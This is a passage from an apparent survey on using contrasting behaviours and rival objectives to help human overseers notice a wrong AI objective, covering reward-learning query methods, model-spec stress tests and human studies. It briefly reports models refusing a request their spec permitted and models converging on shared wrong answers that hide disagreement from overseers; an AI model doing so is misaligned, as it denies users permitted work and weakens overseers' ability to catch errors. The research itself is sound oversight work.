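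Comparing whole reward functions can be difficult if they differ in many ways. Mindermann and colleagues therefore tried a second format, in which the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets one or a few of the rest. The designer might use a slider that shows how the behavior changes. This format worked well with one adjustable weight. The questions could also be simpler than the objective. The program recovered objectives with hundreds of interactions between features, even though every reward function it showed was a plain weighted sum.

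Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that this method would not have saved the lava robot if the fixed environment had no lava. They suggest choosing environments as well, which He and Dragan later did. A program that searched over both environments and reward functions could find the map with lava and then compare A and B on it. Neither team tested that combination.

### Asking only what affects the best policy

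Information gain counts every bit equally, including bits that don't affect what the system does. Suppose the lava penalty is either 3 or 10, and on every map the robot will face, going around a lava cell takes fewer than 3 extra steps, so the robot takes the detour under either penalty. A program could invent a map with a 4-step route through one lava cell and a 10-step route around it. The route through lava is better if the penalty is 3 (−7 against −10) and worse if it is 10 (−14 against −10). With β at 0.5, the overseer's answer would provide about 0.39 bits, but it wouldn't change any route the robot takes.

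Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid questions that wouldn't help identify the best policy. In their example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know, and it can take only four steps. The map contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two policies could plausibly be best, and both collect the cherry and skip the pear. The robot therefore only needs to ask about the apple and the corn, whereas an ordinary program would ask about all four foods.

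The method samples reward functions from the posterior and finds a good policy for each. Then it chooses a question in two steps:

1. It finds the two policies for which the difference in total reward is most uncertain.
2. It picks the question whose answer would reveal most about that difference.

In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to travel along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated short clips of movement. After 20 ratings, the robot's regret was 2.4 with this method, compared with 13.3 for ordinary information gain and 11.8 for random questions. With a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 17.2 and 15. The method's learned reward functions were more accurate where accuracy affected the choice of policy, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

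The advantage was smaller in other tests. In a driving task, the method only slightly outperformed ordinary information gain. Across a set of standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few tasks.

This efficiency creates a serious risk for oversight. Lindner and colleagues designed the method to find a good policy for one environment, and they warn that the reward function it learns may not carry over to others. On a map without lava, for instance, questions about lava would not help the program find a good policy, so it is unlikely to ask them. They suggest that a future version could consider a range of environments. That range would have to include environments where a wrong objective would do harm, not just those already in use.

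### Looking for the greatest regret

Information gain also ignores how much is at stake. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where uncertainty about the objective could cost the most. For each environment, their criterion is:

smallest over policies π of [sum over *R* of P(*R*) × (best total under *R* − total of π under *R*)]

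The part in square brackets is the expected regret of a policy, given the current beliefs about the reward function. The program finds the policy that minimizes this regret, then looks for the environment where even that policy does badly.

Suppose A and B are equally likely. On the lava map, the short route has a regret of 0 points if A is right and 16 if B is right, so its expected regret is 8. The detour has a regret of 4 points if A is right and 0 if B is right, so its expected regret is 2. The map therefore scores 2, the lower of the two. A map without lava scores 0 because the same route is best under both hypotheses.

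The two criteria can give different answers when one hypothesis is unlikely but would have serious consequences if true. Suppose the robot may also have to drive over power cables. There is a 2 percent chance that people would want a penalty of 1,000 points for each cable, and a 98 percent chance that they would want no penalty. One map has a 4-step route over two cables and an 8-step route around them.

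| Map | Information gain (β = 0.5) | Smallest expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| No lava or cables | 0 bits | 0 points |
| Lava, with A and B equally likely | 0.72 bits | 2 points |
| Cables, with a 2 percent chance of a heavy penalty | 0.06 bits | 3.9 points |

A program that maximizes information would ask about lava before cables, because it can already predict the answer about cables fairly well. A program that looks for regret would reverse the order, which is probably better for an overseer worried about disasters.

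But regret is easier to distort, because a far-fetched hypothesis can dominate the search if its penalties are large enough. Doubling all the numbers in one hypothesis also doubles its regret without changing what the robot would do under it.

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) avoids the scale problem by using ratios of costs. For every pair of hypotheses, the program takes the best route under each one, calculates its cost under the other, and divides that by the lowest possible cost under that other hypothesis. On the lava map, the short route costs 24 under B, where the best route costs 8, so the ratio is 3. The detour costs 8 under A, where the best route costs 4, so the ratio is 2. The program adds the two ratios, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both hypotheses, and shows the person the pair of routes with the highest result.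 Each route is the best one under some hypothesis, so this produces a true contrast.

Wilde and colleagues used simulated users to compare this with Bıyık and colleagues' method. In a simple driving task, information gain estimated the weights more accurately, but both methods produced about equally good driving because many different weights lead to the same route. Regret did better when they added more features to the driving task, and also for a robot crossing a site with 18 areas that users might want it to avoid or prefer. In the robot task, nearly all the regret trials had found the best route after five questions, while the information-gain trials still had an average error of about 15 percent after eight.

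The regret questions were also easier to answer, although the method doesn't explicitly aim for that. In the simple driving task, simulated users gave the right answer with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for information gain. Routes that differ greatly in cost are easier to tell apart. This doesn't show that real people would find the questions easier, because the simulated users followed a formula in which larger differences automatically mean fewer mistakes.

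Kleine Buening and colleagues tested whole environments rather than pairs of routes, and learned from demonstrations rather than choices. In their maze, an expert heads for the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava, and the program can move the walls but not the goals or the lava. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, the program had located all three goals and most or all of the lava. Three rounds in the same maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random mazes didn't reveal all the goals either, and in some the expert could demonstrate nothing because there was no route to any goal. The regret criterion tends to rule out such mazes, because no policy has much regret when every policy fails.

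Choosing environments by regret helped less consistently in harder simulated tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, it scored 71 in new versions of a continuous maze and 69 for a swimming robot, compared with 53 for random environments in both. For two other robots, random environments did slightly better (56 against 52, and 40 against 35). In three of the four tasks, even random environments clearly beat collecting all the demonstrations in one environment. A designer who can't run an elaborate search may still gain a lot from varying the environments at random.

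### Value conflicts in language models

These formulas need a list of hypotheses with probabilities, which nobody has for the objectives of a large language model. A cruder approach is to ask many models the same question and look for disagreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* to find weak points in a *model spec*, a company's written description of how its models should behave.

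Researchers started with 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs, and three language models wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting in 30 minutes saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. Doing exactly what the user asks conflicts with serving the business well. Many first drafts were too neutral to force a choice, so the models also wrote two slanted versions of each request, one favoring each value. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

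Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and then matched each model's answer to a point on that range. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the 12 models' scores on whichever of the scenario's two values divided them more. Zhang and colleagues treated 1.5 or more as high, so a scenario where half the models scored 5 and half scored 2 would just qualify. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

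To see whether disagreement pointed to problems in the written rules, the researchers checked the answers of the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed spec public at the time. Three language models acted as judges, and an answer failed if most judges found that it broke the rules or that its compliance was unclear.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
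|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most interesting because when five models give very different answers and all fail, the rules may be at fault. In a further sample, all five failed in 9.7 percent of high-disagreement scenarios, compared with 0.7 percent of low-disagreement ones.

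Some of these cases exposed contradictions in the spec, which told models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid giving help that could cause harm. If a request had both a legitimate research use and a dangerous one, a model could break one rule by answering and the other by refusing. Others exposed vague wording. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges faulted both for not being objective, though it is unclear what an objective answer would have been.

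The spec also had gaps. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. All the answers passed, so the spec did not rank the helpful ones higher.

The judges also often disagreed. Each pair gave the same verdict on roughly 70 percent of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues traced most of these disagreements to different readings of the rules. This supports their view that the wording is ambiguous, but also makes the failure rates above less precise.

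Disagreement between models is a rougher guide than information gain. Each model contributes one score, so the measure can't separate a lasting difference in values from ordinary variation between answers. Like disagreement within an ensemble, it also misses mistakes that all the models share. For example, all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Refusing may have been the better choice, but it conflicted with the spec, which said that no topic was off limits and that models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

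In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Some of the contradictions that Zhang and colleagues found in the 2025 version may be gone. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in substance to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in hard cases. A search for scenarios where models disagree could supply harder examples. OpenAI could then compare the conflicting answers and decide which it had meant.

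## Whether contrasts help people notice a wrong objective

A program can find the one map where rival objectives lead to different routes, but this achieves little if the overseer looks at the routes and approves the wrong one. Only experiments with people can show whether contrasts prevent such mistakes, and researchers have run few of them. (He and Dragan's robotics experts saw only what their current reward function would make the car do, so their study could not answer the question.)

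The most direct test comes from Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. They showed people a robot's plan and asked whether it was the best plan for a given set of priorities. Half of the plans came from an objective with different priorities, so participants had to notice when a plan didn't match the priorities they were given.

### Showing the plans a robot rejected

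The robot in this study delivers packages inside a building. A good route is quick, avoids collisions and keeps out of areas where the robot would disturb people. The robot's objective combines these three concerns into one cost:

cost = *k*₁ × travel time + *k*₂ × expected collisions + *k*₃ × intrusiveness

A mistake in the weights leads to a bad route. If *k*₃ is too small, for example, the robot cuts through private areas to save time.

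A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no other plan improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. Someone with different priorities might well prefer a different Pareto-optimal plan, so these plans make natural rivals to the robot's choice. The program finds them in four steps:

1. It computes the best plan under the robot's current weights.
2. It picks one concern, such as travel time, and sets a target that is better than the current plan achieves.
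3. It gives travel time a very small weight and looks for the plan that does best on the other two concerns while meeting the target.
4. It does the same for collisions and intrusiveness. If the current plan is already as good as possible on one of these, there is no alternative to show for it.

The target in step 2 has to be far enough from the current plan. Otherwise the program may find a route that saves two seconds, and the overseer will learn nothing from it. But a very ambitious target may be impossible to meet, so the program can also accept a plan that misses the target, at a penalty, as long as it improves on the current plan.

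The overseer sees the robot's plan and one to three alternatives on a map, with a short text about the gains and losses of each. In one example, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would mean 0.4 more expected collisions. The overseer's priorities determine whether that is a good decision. If a second of travel costs $1 and a collision costs $200, the shorter route saves $300 of time and adds $80 of expected collision costs, so the robot chose badly. If a collision costs $1,000, the shorter route adds $400 of expected collision costs, so the robot was right to reject it. A person who sees only the robot's plan can add up its cost but can't tell whether a cheaper plan exists.

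The text always defends the robot's choice by concluding that the gains are not worth the losses. This could have persuaded people to accept bad plans, which makes the results more impressive.

### Right and wrong verdicts

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and excluded 7 who failed basic checks. Each of the other 99 received a price list like the one above and judged three plans, which gave 297 answers. Everyone saw the robot's plan on a map, along with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty people also saw the alternatives. After each judgment, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

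The researchers analyzed the verdicts with a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the *odds*. The odds of a correct verdict are the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. For a typical person and a typical question, the result was:

log-odds of a correct verdict = 0.75 + 1.34 × (alternatives shown) − 1.01 × (misaligned plan)

Each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. A plan is *misaligned* if it came from an objective that didn't match the participant's price list. For a misaligned plan without alternatives, the log-odds are 0.75 − 1.01 = −0.26, so the odds are exp(−0.26) = 0.77 and the probability is 0.77 / 1.77, or 44 percent. The table gives all four cases, with the average confidence from a similar regression.

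| Robot's plan | Alternatives shown | Correct verdicts | Confidence (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | No | 44% | 2.82 |
| Misaligned | Yes | 75% | 3.24 |
| Aligned | No | 68% | 2.83 |
| Aligned | Yes | 89% | 3.25 |

Seeing the alternatives multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by exp(1.34), or about 3.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. It made participants about 1.7 times as likely to be correct on misaligned plans and 1.3 times as likely on aligned ones. Sukkerd and colleagues wrongly describe the result as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which is impossible because 3.8 times 44 percent is 167 percent. Odds ratios and ratios of probabilities are nearly the same only for rare events. For example, an odds ratio of 3.8 would raise a 1 percent chance to 3.7 percent.

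The percentages are regression estimates, not raw counts. The regression assumes that alternatives change the log-odds by the same amount for both kinds of plan. The researchers found no significant sign that this was false, but with 297 answers they could have missed a moderate difference.

When people saw the alternatives, the share of misaligned plans they rejected rose from 44 to 75 percent, while the share of aligned plans they rejected fell from 32 to 11 percent. The benefit therefore did not come from general suspicion, which would have made people reject more plans of both kinds.

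Confidence was much less informative. Without alternatives, people judged misaligned plans slightly worse than chance, but they were as confident in those judgments as in their judgments of aligned plans. Seeing the alternatives raised confidence by about 0.4 points for both kinds of plan. An overseer's confidence would therefore not have helped identify the plans that needed another look.

The main weakness of the study is that participants didn't use their own priorities. The researchers needed to know which verdicts were correct, so they gave participants lists of how much each outcome counted and allowed calculators. With such a list, much of the task is arithmetic that a computer could do without an overseer. Real overseers rarely know how many seconds they would give up to avoid a collision, and contrasts are partly meant to help them work that out. The group that saw alternatives also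 had more information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a contrast from the effect of extra facts about the building.

### Comparing two agents on video

A trained agent that makes thousands of decisions has no single plan to draw on a map. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) presents an algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, that finds moments when two agents would act differently and shows what each would do next. The algorithm requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

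1. One agent, the leader, acts in the simulator. At each step, the program also computes what the second agent would do.
2. When the two choices differ, the program saves the situation and lets the second agent act on its own for a fixed number of steps.
3. The program restores the saved situation, and the leader continues until the next disagreement.
4. After 10 simulations, the program ranks the disagreements by importance.
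5. It picks the top five, leaving out those that overlap too much, and makes a video in which both agents appear on the screen at once.
6. It repeats everything with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which situations come up.

Step 4 is the most difficult. Any two agents disagree constantly about trivial things, such as whether to pass a car on the left or the right. The program therefore looks at where each agent ends up. Let *x* be the leader's last state and *y* the second agent's last state. *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values that the two agents assign to a state, meaning the reward they expect from there on, rescaled so that each agent's values run from 0 to 1. The importance of the disagreement is:

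| [*V*₁(*x*) + *V*₂(*x*)] − [*V*₁(*y*) + *V*₂(*y*)] |

Suppose two agents play Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a busy road and a river. The leader's frog ends up on a safe log, a position the agents value at 0.8 and 0.9. The other frog ends up in front of a car, a position they value at 0.2 and 0.3. The clip's importance is the difference between the two totals, |1.7 − 0.5| = 1.2, so it would rank high.

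Suppose a fast driver ends up close behind another car, while a cautious driver ends up with a large gap. Each agent values its own outcome at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3. The two agents' values for each outcome add up to 1.2, so the importance is zero. The formula gives more importance to cases where one agent blunders by both agents' standards, and it can rank a pure conflict of values last, even though that is the case an overseer most needs to see to catch a wrong objective.

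Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, offer a way around this. They keep a disagreement only if it meets three conditions:

- Both agents strongly prefer their own action.
- Both agents see the situation as about equally promising.
- Each agent values its own outcome about as highly as the other agent values its own.

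The researchers applied the filter to two simulated drivers merging into another lane. The driver that prefers safety can slow down and merge behind the car already there, while the one that prefers speed can merge in front of it. The two drivers meet the third condition, since each rates its own outcome 0.9. The two frogs don't, because the leader rates its own outcome 0.8 and the other rates its own only 0.3. If a designer combined this filter with side-by-side videos, the overseer would be more likely to see clashes between objectives than differences in skill.

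### Two experiments with DISAGREEMENTS

Amitai and Amir compared their videos with those from an older method, HIGHLIGHTS, which summarizes each agent separately. HIGHLIGHTS picks moments when an agent's best action is much better than its second-best. Two agents may well agree at such moments, so their videos can look alike even if they behave differently elsewhere.

In the first experiment, 74 people tried to pick the better of two Frogger agents. The best of the three agents averaged 110,000 points. Another, which couldn't see oncoming cars as well, averaged 55,000, and a third, trained for half as long, averaged 50,000. One group watched a separate highlight video for each agent, and the other watched the side-by-side videos. The side-by-side group chose correctly more often for all three pairs. The difference was statistically significant even for the two weaker agents (p = 0.018), and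 p was below 0.001 for both pairs that included the best agent.

Participants' written comments suggest why the separate videos misled them. Several clips of the best agent were fine, but one apparently showed its frog leaping back and forth between logs, and participants called the agent indecisive. They couldn't see how the other agent handled the same logs, so they couldn't tell whether this was a mistake. The groups didn't differ significantly in confidence, though one was considerably more accurate.

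This experiment is about skill, since every agent's objective was a high score. The second experiment comes closer to testing whether people can detect a wrong objective. Its three driving agents were all rewarded for avoiding collisions. One was also rewarded for speed and for a clear lane ahead, another for keeping its distance from nearby vehicles, and the third for speed and staying in the right-hand lane. Forty-five people watched both types of video for different pairs of agents and judged which agent showed a given trait more strongly. The reward functions determined the correct answers.

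The results were much less convincing. The side-by-side videos did better than the highlights for the distance-keeping and right-lane agents (p = 0.014), but mostly because the highlights happened to show the distance-keeping agent only in the right-hand lane. For the other pair, the side-by-side videos had no clear advantage, and they did worse on one question, although not significantly (p = 0.187). In the chosen clips, the clear-lane agent had an empty lane, so it drove faster than the right-lane agent and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance. All the clips were accurate, but five clips were too few to convey the agent's objective.

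The importance formula may have contributed to these weak results, because it was meant to detect blunders, and the drivers being compared were all competent but had different goals. The study didn't test this explanation.

### When a complete description works better

A contrast saves effort by leaving out what two behaviors have in common, but that omission can also make the contrast harder to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared contrasts with complete descriptions of an agent in a 20-by-20 maze.

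Participants first memorized the strategy of a player called Alice: move up in the lower half of the maze, move down in the upper half, and stay put if that way is blocked. They then studied a decision tree describing another player and predicted that player's next move from a given square. A complete tree listed an action for every case. A contrastive tree listed an action only where the player differed from Alice and marked all other cases as the same as Alice. Small trees had 4 or 5 endpoints and large ones had 9 or 10.

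| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so they treated response time as their main measure. People never responded faster with contrastive trees than with complete ones, even when the contrastive trees were half the size. They also rated small complete trees as easier to use than contrastive trees of either size.

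These results cover 51 of 87 people, because the other 36 failed the practice questions. The 51 remembered Alice's strategy well (98 percent passed a test on it), so forgetting doesn't explain the result. They may have needed longer to apply a rule from memory than to read an action off the screen.

Narayanan and colleagues point out that their task differs from Amitai and Amir's. Someone predicting an agent's move in any square needs to know the whole policy, including the parts that match Alice's, while someone choosing between two agents only needs to know how they differ. An overseer deciding whether a robot should cross lava is making the second kind of judgment, and doesn't need to know how it drives on grass. But if the overseer also wants to predict what the robot will do on maps they haven't seen, a contrast may be the wrong tool.

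The studies also compared contrasts with different alternatives. The complete trees reproduced the player's behavior in at least 99 percent of sampled squares. The highlight videos showed only five short clips of each agent, so they left out nearly all of its behavior. A contrast is unlikely to help people more than a full description that fits on one screen, but it is likely to help more than a few clips chosen without regard to the other agent. No one can fit a full description of a driving policy or a language model on a screen, so the comparison with clips is more relevant to most AI systems. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrasts to do better as complete descriptions get larger.

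In addition, participants in the maze study had to keep one side of the contrast in mind, while those in the studies by Sukkerd and by Amitai and Amir saw both sides on the screen. A designer can easily provide this by drawing both routes in full, rather than describing one of them as the same as before up to the third corner.

### Actions, consequences and words

A display can show a system's actions or their consequences. For the two lava routes, a list of actions would show four moves for the short route and eight for the detour. A list of consequences would instead show that the short route crosses two lava cells and arrives four steps sooner.

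van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, developed a method for the second kind of display. A user asks why the agent moves up and then right instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The program answers in four steps:

1. It builds a rival policy by adding a bonus to the value of the actions the user suggested. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the rival policy gradually returns to the agent's usual behavior.
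2. It simulates both policies from the current state.
3. It translates the simulated states into terms people understand, such as being in a forest or next to a monster.
4. It reports the outcomes that occur under one policy but not the other.

The rival here comes from the user's question, but the same display would work for a rival objective. In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations and picked the more helpful one. They tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to those of a single action, and detailed explanations to brief ones. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't show which display would help people find a mistake. The maze was also so simple that the best next move was usually obvious.

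A list of consequences leaves out an outcome unless someone has written it down and trained a program to recognize it, which is a serious weakness for oversight. A designer who forgot lava in the reward function could easily forget it here too. The display would then show only that one route is four steps shorter, which makes the route through lava look better. A drawing of the map shows the lava whether or not anybody thought to list it. It is therefore safer to provide both a list and a map, as Sukkerd and colleagues did with their maps and figures.

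Another option is to describe the behavior in words. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, had a language model read records of an agent's behavior and summarize its strategy. In a study with 192 people, 75.5 percent preferred the written summary to a highlight video. Each participant then used one type of summary to pick out the agent it described from three short clips. The two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant differences, but for one agent the readers were noticeably more confident than the viewers.

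Written summaries can also contain mistakes. Admoni and colleagues checked each statement against human experts' observations and found an average precision of 84 percent, counting partial matches as half. One summary included the statement that an agent frequently checks for walls, which none of the experts had seen. Such an error would be harmless in most uses, but it could mislead in a contrast between two summaries, which might consist of little more than one or two statements. The researchers leave comparisons between policies, including policies trained on different reward functions, to future work.

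These preferences are a poor basis for choosing a display. People liked the written summaries much more but performed about the same with them. Amitai and Amir's participants performed much better with side-by-side videos in the frog game but were not significantly more satisfied.

### Language models

A brief search of studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that tested whether contrasts help people detect a wrong objective in a language model. The most closely related studies cover parts of the problem.

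*Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) reports an experiment in which 18 people played the board game Risk through a planner based on a language model. Each person described a strategy in their own words, and the system then followed it, ignored it and played only to win, or deliberately worked against it. This solves the main problem with Sukkerd and colleagues' price lists, because the participants used their own intentions and the researchers still knew when the system was violating them. But the participants rated the system's alignment, transparency, usability and trustworthiness on 7-point scales. A low rating for a system that works against someone is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often people would have noticed the violation or wrongly accused a system that was following their strategy. The experiment also didn't have people compare rival behaviors in the same game position.

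Random variation is a bigger problem with language models than with planned routes, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model adds a safety warning to 60 percent of its answers under one objective and to 30 percent under another. If the overseer sees one answer from each, there is a 46 percent chance that both or neither will contain a warning, and a 12 percent chance that only the answer from the less cautious objective will contain one. A single pair would be uninformative or misleading 58 percent of the time.

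*Beyond One Output* (2026) addresses this problem with a graph that summarizes many answers. In one experiment, 40 people looked at 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts. They judged which prompt mentioned something more often, and which prompt had probably produced a given sentence. An overseer comparing rival objectives would need the same skills. In the example above, 20 answers from each objective would contain about 12 warnings under one and 6 under the other, a difference that is easier to notice than in a single pair of answers. The participants didn't judge whether either prompt matched what somebody wanted, so the experiment tests whether people can see a difference but not whether they can recognize a wrong objective.

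Chen and colleagues addressed objectives more directly with Obj-Disco, their method for finding what a reward model encourages. It illustrates each objective with examples of how answers changed during training, choosing ones that show the trend clearly and differ in content. Participants rated these examples as more faithful to the underlying objective than the alternatives. These ratings, like those in the Risk experiment, don't measure how often people would notice a wrong objective.

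Another study gives reason to measure accuracy and confidence separately. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. The study tested ordinary explanations, not contrasts, but contrasts could have the same effect. Overseers who see two answers may feel they have checked thoroughly even if neither answer reveals the problem.

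Some work also uses language models in place of the human judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model decide which of two strong models was right when they disagreed on difficult exam questions. The table gives the weaker model's average accuracy with different kinds of help.

| What the judge saw | Correct answers |
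|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate in which each model defended its answer | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the models looked for the source of their disagreement and could switch answers | 62.1% |

Two separate arguments did better on average than a debate, which is mildly encouraging for contrasts, because contrasts also put two independent products side by side. However, results from a model judging exam questions are weak evidence about how people judge objectives, because the questions have correct answers that don't depend on the judge's wishes.

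The best method in the table also removes the disagreement that would alert an overseer. With this method, the two models nearly always reached the same answer, and one of the judges accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. When the shared answer is wrong, Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. An overseer may be safer seeing the original disagreement, even if an exchange between the models would resolve it.

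### What a proper test would measure

A test for language models would need an objective with a known flaw. Researchers could, for instance, have participants write instructions for how an assistant should handle a set of requests, then change one instruction before it reaches the model. Half of the cases would use the altered instructions and half the originals. Researchers could then score each verdict as right or wrong according to what the participants themselves wanted.

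One group of participants would see a single answer to each request. A second would see two answers produced under the same instructions, and a third would see two unlabeled answers, one produced under the original instructions and one under the altered instructions. If the third group did better than the second, the benefit could not come merely from reading more text.

The test should count *hits*, where people reject behavior that comes from a wrong objective, separately from *false alarms*, where they reject behavior that comes from the right one. An overall percentage of correct answers can hide the difference, especially if wrong objectives are rare in practice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 robot plans come from a wrong objective, and overseers perform as in Sukkerd and colleagues' study:

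| | Wrong plans caught | Good plans rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without alternatives | 22 of 50 | 305 of 950 | 7% |
| With alternatives | 37 of 50 | 105 of 950 | 26% |

Even with contrasts, about three out of four rejections would be mistaken, and each mistaken rejection could lead a designer to change an objective that was already right. Overseers might also catch a smaller share of wrong plans when nearly all the plans they see are fine, so a realistic test would include some long runs of good behavior.

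An oversight program should record people's confidence in every verdict and compare it between the flaws they catch and the flaws they miss. If people are less sure when they miss a flaw, the program can send low-confidence verdicts to a second person. If they are equally sure in both cases, as in the robot study, asking for confidence won't help find the missed flaws.

Time is the fourth measure. Two answers take longer to read than one, so a fair test may compare a contrast with two single answers to different requests. In the maze study, a disadvantage appeared in response times but not in accuracy. If a contrast helps an overseer catch 10 percent more flaws per case but halves the number of cases they get through, they catch fewer flaws overall.

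Asking people what they think is wrong would help, because a steered answer can be muddled for reasons unrelated to its objective. Someone who rejects such an answer for its bad reasoning is counted as having detected the wrong objective, even though they didn't notice it.

Such a test would have to be larger than most of the studies so far. Researchers would need about 350 independent answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 70 percent correct. Sukkerd and colleagues had 297 answers in total. That was enough to detect an effect as large as theirs, but the effect may well be smaller when people have to consult their own values instead of a price list.

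## Correcting the objective from the overseer's answer

After an overseer picks a route, a program updates the probability of each rival objective. The arithmetic is easy, but the size of the update depends on assumptions about the overseer that may be wrong.

### One vote for the detour

On the map with lava, the short route totals −4 under hypothesis A (no lava penalty) and −24 under hypothesis B (10 points per lava cell). The detour totals −8 under both. Suppose each hypothesis starts with probability one half, the program models the overseer's choices with Bradley-Terry at β = 0.5, and the overseer picks the detour.

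1. If A is right, the chance of this choice was 1 / (1 + exp(0.5 × 4)), or 0.119.
2. If B is right, the chance was 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × 16)), or 0.9997.
3. Multiplying each chance by its prior of one half gives 0.060 for A and 0.500 for B.
4. The new probability of B is 0.500 / (0.060 + 0.500), or 0.89.

A second vote for the detour would raise the probability of B to 99 percent if it was independent of the first. Showing the same map again to someone who misread it would not produce an independent vote.

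The result depends heavily on the assumed β.

| Assumed β | Probability of B after a vote for the detour | Probability of B after a vote for the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 98% | 1 in 9 million |

Suppose a tired overseer wants B but has a true β of 0.1, so they pick the short route by mistake 17 percent of the time. After one such mistake, a program that uses the correct β lowers the probability of B to 22 percent, and two votes for the detour bring it back above 50 percent. A program that uses a β of 1 needs four votes for the detour to get back above 50 percent.

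Underestimating the overseer does less damage. With an assumed β of 0.1, the program needs four votes for the detour to reach 95 percent confidence, even if the overseer never makes a mistake. That wastes the overseer's time, but the program's beliefs still move in the right direction. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) also found that overestimating β made the inferred rewards worse in tests with simulated shortsighted demonstrations.

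A designer can't estimate β from ordinary answers alone. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating it requires a calibration reward function, meaning questions for which the designer already knows what the person is supposed to want. The price lists in Sukkerd and colleagues' robot study could serve this purpose, but people may answer more reliably with a price list and a calculator than when they consult their own values.

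### Other ways to answer

Choosing a route only moves probability between hypotheses the program already has. If people also care about power cables, but neither A nor B includes them, no number of votes will produce a cable penalty.

The overseer could instead reject both routes. A Bradley-Terry model of two options only covers choosing one or the other, so the designer has to add "neither" as a third option. If A or B were right, one of the two routes would be the best available, and a reliable overseer would have little reason to reject both. A rejection therefore suggests that the right objective isn't on the list, but it doesn't show what that objective is. The AI could respond by falling back on some safe default behavior, as Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) recommend in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* for cases where a person does something the robot had considered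 impossible.

A designer could also rewrite the objective, for example by adding a penalty of 5 points per lava cell. Under inverse reward design, the 5 is only evidence that the true penalty is probably above 2. A program that took the 5 literally would drive through a lava cell to save six steps, which the designer may not have intended.

Naming the missing consideration can help more than many votes. An overseer who points out the cables gives the program a new feature to consider, as in He and Dragan's system. But somebody still has to write code that recognizes cables, and the program still has to learn how bad they are.

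### Options the overseer didn't consider

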